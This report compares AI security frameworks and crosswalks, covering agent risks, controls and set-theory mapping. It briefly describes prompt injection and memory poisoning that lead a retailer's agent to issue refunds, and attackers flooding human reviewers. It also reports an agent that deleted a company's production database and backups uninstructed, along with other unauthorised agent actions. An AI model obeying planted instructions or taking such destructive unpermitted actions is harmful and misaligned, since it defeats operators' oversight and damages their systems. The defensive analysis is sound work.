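| Framework | Where the event would probably go |
|---|---|
| Databricks | Memory Poisoning for the false fact; Tool Misuse for the refund |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Prompt injection as the threat; altered memory and unwanted refunds as its effects |
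| OWASP's agentic top ten | ASI06 for the memory; ASI02 for the refund; possibly ASI01 |
| CoSAI's MCP paper | Prompt injection, under T4 |
| SP 800-53 | AC-06 Least Privilege, to limit what the agent can refund; SI-10 Information Input Validation |

Only the first three draw attention to the delay between the message and the refund, which is what makes the event hard to investigate.

### Thirty-five risks and six controls

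Before the extension, Databricks had 62 risks and 67 controls, slightly more than one control for each risk. For agents, it added about one control for every six risks:

| New control | Agent risks it applies to |
|---|---|
| Use securely hosted, managed MCP servers | 19 |
| Securely host custom MCP servers | 17 |
| Securely connect to external MCP servers | 14 |
| Log and register AI agents | 14 |
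| Register prompts | 5 |
| Securely store and reuse agent state | 2 |

One explanation is that existing controls are mostly sufficient. Every one of the 35 risks has at least one older control, and about five-sixths of the links between agent risks and controls lead to older ones. Monitoring audit logs alone applies to 33 risks. Databricks also examines the "lethal trifecta", security researchers' term for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted input and the ability to act. It recommends nine controls for breaking up this combination, eight of which predate the extension. Least privilege, human approval and isolation were also already in the framework, as their control numbers show, although Veuve and colleagues present them as new controls for agents.

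Other publishers also rely partly on existing security categories and standards for agents. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that flaws that let attackers run code through MCP typically fall under existing categories in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software weaknesses. AIUC-1 is written for agents but leaves ordinary security to older standards.

The other explanation is that lists of controls lag behind lists of risks, because people can describe an attack before they know how to stop it. Three of the six new controls concern the hosting and connection of MCP servers, the part of an agent most like ordinary software. The only new control for the three risks that arise among several agents is to log and register those agents. Databricks offers no new control against attackers who flood human reviewers with requests, and one of the five older controls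 it lists for this risk is human review, the safeguard these attackers target. Databricks says companies should design reviews around the limits of human attention, but a company with that aim would still have to work out how many approvals one person can handle in an hour.

OWASP adds that methods for testing the security of agents are still developing. A company may therefore have the right controls but no reliable way to show that they work.

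The ratio can't settle the question, because it depends on how finely a publisher divides each list. Databricks counts excessive permissions twice, once at each end of the connection, and published lists of agent threats range from OWASP's ten to the 193 that Nguyen and colleagues assembled. A control can also expand without adding to the count. OWASP's control on least privilege now covers refusing access by default, giving agents their own identities and issuing permissions that last for one task, which would give an engineer plenty of new work.

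The first explanation seems right about the kinds of work involved, and the second about the instructions. Organisations already have people who manage access, check suppliers and read logs, and these people will do much of the work of securing agents, though they often lack detailed instructions. For example, an entry on limiting an agent's access gives the retailer's identity team the correct goal, but not a method for changing the agent's permissions for each customer.

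### When nobody attacks

In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses, found mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's entire production database and its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Familiar controls such as narrower permissions and backups out of the agent's reach would have helped.

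This event is hard to place in a framework arranged by attack, because there was no attacker. Databricks' entry for misaligned behaviour comes close, but its definition requires an input that exploits the agent's reasoning. Databricks describes rogue agents as "malicious or compromised". CoSAI's MCP paper excludes alignment (whether a model pursues the goals people intend) except where it affects security. The best match is OWASP's ASI10, which includes self-directed action, but it is an exception in a list that otherwise covers mostly manipulation and technical weaknesses.

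In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or safeguards an operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The National Law Review explains that "uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection.

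This gives accidents like the one at PocketOS a possible category of their own, which would already have cases to cover. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October. The article, written by a co-founder of a security company, objects that leaving out prompt injection creates a blind spot for the organisations that agents harm.

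The objection has some force, because the cause of an incident may not be obvious at first. If the retailer's agent issued 500 wrong refunds overnight, staff would have to stop it and recover the money whether a customer had tricked it or it had made its own mistake. NIST is considering a similar division in its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The retailer might need both parts until staff had read the agent's logs.

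## How are frameworks mapped to one another, and what does the mapping lose?

Few companies use only one framework. The retailer might hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, test its assistant against OWASP's list and answer to an auditor who works from SP 800-53. It would like to do each piece of work once and count it for all three. To help with this, publishers offer crosswalks, which are tables that link the entries of one framework to those of another. How far the retailer can rely on a crosswalk depends on what each link means, which many publishers don't explain.

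### What a link asserts

The simplest crosswalk records only that two entries are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) gives the example of a link between an identity governance control and SP 800-53's account management control. A reader can't tell from the link whether the two controls are equivalent or merely overlap, or whether one is part of the other or has to come first. The link saves some searching, but the reader still has to study both controls.

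NIST's method, which Scarfone and colleagues describe, includes more informative kinds of link. One comes from set theory and is easiest to follow if each control is a set of requirements. Two controls, A and B, can then have five relationships. The numbers in this table stand for requirements:

| Relationship of A to B | A | B | What a company that meets A must still do for B |
|---|---|---|---|
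| Equal | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Nothing |
| Subset | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Superset | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | Nothing |
| Intersecting | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| None | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3 and 4 |

A crosswalk that doesn't label the type of each link would show the first four rows identically, although the company has more work to do in two of them.

Whoever links two controls also has to choose whether to compare their wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework contain almost the same sentence about managing identities, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two entries intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

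Comparing titles alone is riskier. The Art of Service, a company that sells crosswalks, describes an error in its own data in *Cross-Framework Mapping*. It had linked "Access to cloud customer data", a criterion in the German cloud standard C5, to access-restriction controls from eight frameworks. But the criterion requires a provider to tell customers within 72 hours that somebody has accessed their data.

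The five relationships suit lists of the same kind, such as two control catalogues, but not links between an attack and a control, since prompt injection is not a subset of input filtering. NIST has a second style for entries of different kinds, in which one entry "supports" another as an example of how to achieve it, a necessary part of it or a prerequisite for it. However, Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers no way to map a technology's components to threats and countermeasures, which is the main purpose of a component-based framework.

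### Why links can't always be chained

Suppose that one crosswalk links control A to control B, and another links B to control C. It is tempting to conclude that A and C are related too, but they may have nothing in common:

| Control | Requirements |
|---|---|
| A: departing staff | (1) collect laptops; (2) hold exit interviews; (3) close accounts |
| B: account management | (3) close accounts; (4) approve new accounts; (5) record account changes |
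| C: logging | (5) record account changes; (6) synchronise clocks; (7) keep records for a year |

A and B share one requirement, and so do B and C, but A and C share none. Software that followed the links from A through B to C would credit the retailer with some progress on logging because it collects laptops from people who leave.

Some other chains are safe. If B contains all of A, and C contains all of B, then C contains all of A. If A and C each contain all of B, they share at least B. But if A and C are each only a part of B, they may be different parts. Software can apply these rules only if each link is labelled with the type of relationship and the people who made the links compared the same thing, such as meaning, every time.

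Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, ran a small test of chained mappings. A language model sorted 20 controls from the AI Controls Matrix into the categories of FAIR-CAM, which classifies controls by what they do for risk management, such as preventing losses or supporting decisions. For 11 of the 20, Voicu could also reach a category by following published crosswalks through the CIS Controls, a general list of security measures. The two methods agreed on seven of the 11. Voicu attributes the four disagreements to different interpretations of the same control in the crosswalks.

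The disagreements don't show which route was wrong. The language model agreed closely with a human expert, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But in five of eight specially written pairs, it failed to distinguish a control that assesses a threat from a similarly worded one that resists it. Rewording a control without changing its meaning also changed the model's answer about one time in five. These results matter beyond chaining because Voicu describes language models as a practical necessity for organisations with too many controls to map by hand.

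### One control with eleven counterparts

Different publishers divide the same subject differently, so a crosswalk rarely matches controls one to one. Open Security Architecture links SP 800-53's AC-02, Account Management, to 11 controls in the AI Controls Matrix, ten in the identity and access domain and one in logging. None of the links specifies how the controls relate, so an auditor can't conclude from the mapping that a company that meets AC-02 also meets all 11 controls, or the reverse.

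Each of the 11 matrix controls linked to AC-02 is in turn linked to at least one other control in SP 800-53. IAM-07, on changing and revoking access, is also linked to the controls on people who leave and people who change jobs. Following the published links from AC-02 to the matrix and back shows the chaining problem, because it leads to ten further controls, including SC-07, Boundary Protection, which concerns the edges of a network.

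The number of links a control has doesn't measure its importance. SP 800-53's control on managing cryptographic keys has 16 counterparts in the matrix, five more than its control on account management, because the matrix divides work on keys into many small controls.

A link can also point to items that are related to an outcome but not enough to achieve it. NIST's crosswalk between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 links the outcome of having a way to inventory AI systems to five items on resources: resource documentation in general, data, tools, computing systems and people. A company could document all of these for one project and still have no list of the AI systems it runs.

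Crosswalks go out of date when new editions of the frameworks appear. NIST based its crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 on the final draft, before the standard was published. Open Security Architecture's table predates the renumbering in version 1.1 of the matrix, so some of its links, such as the one from AC-03 to IAM-16, now point to the wrong control. Voicu notes that there is no authoritative crosswalk between the matrix and NIST's documents.

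### OWASP's crosswalk

The OWASP GenAI Security Project published the largest recent crosswalk for AI security in September 2026. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's, MITRE's ATLAS and the EU AI Act. Mapping every vulnerability to every framework would create 1,275 combinations to check and keep current.

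The crosswalk grew out of a project that Emmanuel Guilherme Junior created. CyberRisk Alliance's profile, *Emmanuel Guilherme Junior*, describes him as a senior IT auditor and the main author of OWASP's list of data security risks, one of the lists in the crosswalk. His *GenAI Security Crosswalk* documents an earlier version with 41 vulnerabilities: ten for language model applications, ten for agents and 21 for data security. Each file in that version is meant to show which controls from one framework address a given vulnerability. The documentation mentions notes on individual controls but no type or strength for the links between vulnerabilities and controls.

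The entry for prompt injection in that version leads to quite different kinds of material:

| Linked framework | What the reader finds for prompt injection |
|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques that attackers use, with real incidents |
| Common Weakness Enumeration | The underlying software weakness |
| EU AI Act | Legal duties, by article |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Controls for a security programme |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Test cases, with criteria for passing |
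| MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance | The layer of the system where the problem starts |

Only some of these "address" prompt injection in the ordinary sense. An ATLAS technique describes the attack, and a test case shows whether the attack works. Guilherme Junior acknowledges this difference for MAESTRO, where the links show which team owns a problem. The links also act as a facet, letting a reader sort OWASP's attack lists by component. In that sorting, 52% of the data security risks start in the layer that handles data.

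The retailer with the planted article needs to know whether a linked control would stop the leak, detect it or only limit the damage. The reason given for a link can show this, even if the link has no formal type. RAND, for example, links prompt injection to continuous monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs because monitoring helps to "detect and respond to" crafted inputs. The retailer can therefore see that monitoring will not keep the hidden instructions out of the model's prompt, so the retailer still needs to limit the search to each customer's own orders.

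Guilherme Junior's web tool also lets a company select the frameworks it has implemented and see its gaps within a minute. The results help the company find subjects it has missed altogether, but they are less useful as a score, because a framework's link to prompt injection does not show that the company applied the linked control to its search index. The tool sensibly labels results based only on ticked boxes as unvalidated and gives more credit to companies that upload test results.

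A mapping can also state the type and strength of each link. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2025) applies NIST's set relationships to NIST's profile for generative AI. It marks the outcome on understanding legal requirements for AI as intersecting, by function, with a general control on legal and contractual compliance, and gives the link a strength of 5. That score is a judgement rather than a precise measurement. CoSAI is open about the judgement in its own links from the Risk Map to ATLAS, OWASP and others, which it calls a "best-effort initial population".

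### Linking through shared topics

OpenCRE, an open-source project, links each section of a standard to a shared topic, called a common requirement, and through it to every other section on that topic. This avoids the need for a separate table for every pair of standards. The topics form a hierarchy, so a detailed rule can go under a narrow topic and a general guide under a broad one. OpenCRE covers SP 800-53 and the Common Weakness Enumeration, among others, and the Cloud Security Alliance has added its cloud matrix.

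A hub of this kind saves a great deal of work. With *n* standards, pairwise mapping needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, while a hub needs only *n*:

| Standards | Pairwise crosswalks | Mappings to a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 25 | 300 | 25 |

Suppose ten standards each have 100 sections, and each section has exactly one counterpart in every other standard. Linking them pair by pair would take 4,500 links, but linking them through a hub would take only 1,000. When a standard changes, its editors would also have to revise only one mapping with a hub, instead of nine. Klein Breteler, in *Improving OpenCRE*, makes a similar point about a hand-made table of standards for connected devices, which is hard to maintain because somebody has to update it manually.

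The drawback of a hub is that it connects two sections only through a shared topic, so the sections themselves may have little in common. Under a broad topic such as account management, one section might be about closing accounts and another about recording changes to them. OWASP (2024) describes a feature of OpenCRE that finds how any two standards connect, and a reader who uses it needs to check which topics connect them. Narrower topics reduce this problem. If a topic is a single requirement, such as closing a leaver's accounts, and every linked section contains it, then any two of those sections share at least that requirement. But using narrower topics means that somebody has to define more of them and decide which ones each section contains.

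### MOSAIC and the formal standards

Crosswalks work better when publishers mean the same thing by the same word. In April 2026, several of them formed Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC) at a meeting that the OWASP AI Exchange convened with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. According to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026), the charter members also include NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI, the OWASP GenAI Security Project and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. The Center, which publishes the CIS Controls, is also a member.

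They complain that a practitioner can open ten documents from ten respected bodies and find ten definitions of "AI risk". In its announcement, the SANS Institute (2026) claims that this fragmentation leads to incidents, but the figures beside that claim don't establish it. They come from a workforce survey in which 60% of organizations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps. Conflicting guidance might make skills harder to acquire, but so might a shortage of time or money for training.

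MOSAIC's members planned to agree on definitions of safety, security and risk, and to share information about the scope and timing of their work. They also decided to remain fully independent and not to create new committees. The visible results so far are modest. OWASP's *MOSAIC* repository sets out the group's purpose, members and roadmap. The OWASP AI Exchange has also introduced a taxonomy on OpenCRE that links terms and controls across the participants' standards. In April, SANS described that taxonomy as a beta version. The group does not appear to have published the common definitions yet.

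Two formal standards may provide more common ground. ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems, and prEN 18282 is the draft European security standard that supports the EU AI Act. The OWASP AI Exchange says that its material shaped both, and its contributor list credits people with reviewing the European draft in summer 2026. There is some time left to finish that draft. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

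A standards committee could adopt the AI Exchange's threats but group them by life-cycle stage instead of by asset and impact. So companies that already use the AI Exchange may still need a mapping from it to the finished standards.

Much of this work also involves the same person, Rob van der Veer. He founded the AI Exchange, helped found OpenCRE, has worked on ISO/IEC 27090 and, according to OWASP, is an elected co-editor for the European work on the AI Act. His involvement should help keep the texts consistent, but it also makes any agreement between them weaker evidence for their common approach than agreement between independent groups would be.

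### One common scheme or several linked ones

With a single scheme, new staff would learn one vocabulary, analysts could compare incident counts across organisations, and nobody would have to maintain 300 crosswalks. The retailer could give its supplier and its auditor the same list without wondering whether a code's meaning had changed.

However, the publishers would have to agree on scope as well as headings. A scheme that covered ETSI's duties, MITRE's techniques and the Cloud Security Alliance's audit questions would be very long, and most readers would need only a small part of it. Any omission would also affect everyone who used the scheme. The five governance frameworks that lacked controls on unapproved chatbots show how easily several publishers can miss the same problem, which Huwyler's separate taxonomy included. A common scheme would probably also change more slowly, which is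 a drawback when a protocol for agents can need its own framework within a few years.

Dhiman's proposal, a useful test of how far unification can go, covers three documents on AI governance in general: the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman argues that ordinary crosswalks make the three look interchangeable, although the Act is a law, NIST's framework is voluntary advice and ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for certification. They also differ in scope: the Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, NIST's framework covers managing risk over a system's life, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI work.

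The proposed taxonomy compares the three documents in five layers: their purpose, what they govern, how they define risk, their controls, and the evidence they require. It then sorts the practical work into eight domains so that a company can keep one set of controls and records for all three.

The Act lists employment as a high-risk area, so it can impose strict duties on the system that screens job applicants. The retailer's refund classifier would probably not face those duties, because refund fraud is not among the areas that Dhiman names. Under NIST's framework, the retailer would examine the classifier in context, and might find a serious risk if it often refused honest customers. ISO/IEC 42001 would require the retailer to have a process for making that assessment. A crosswalk that only linked "risk assessment" in all three would hide these differences. Dhiman's taxonomy shows the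 three results side by side, which is the right choice because a low rating under one document doesn't cancel a high rating under another.

The taxonomy helps less with the theft of the classifier. The retailer could use it to store evidence of its access controls in one place. But the three documents are too general to specify which accounts a personnel manager should close, so the retailer would still need SP 800-53 or the AI Controls Matrix. Dhiman also acknowledges that the taxonomy is conceptual, assumes heavy reliance on cloud services, and has not been tested in long-term field studies or controlled experiments.

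Despite its name, the unified taxonomy is more a careful set of links between the originals than a replacement for them. This supports the approach of MOSAIC's members, who want to connect frameworks without merging them. The common definitions they have promised would still be useful, because a crosswalk can't work well if "risk" means a threat in one framework and a threat's likelihood and consequences in another.
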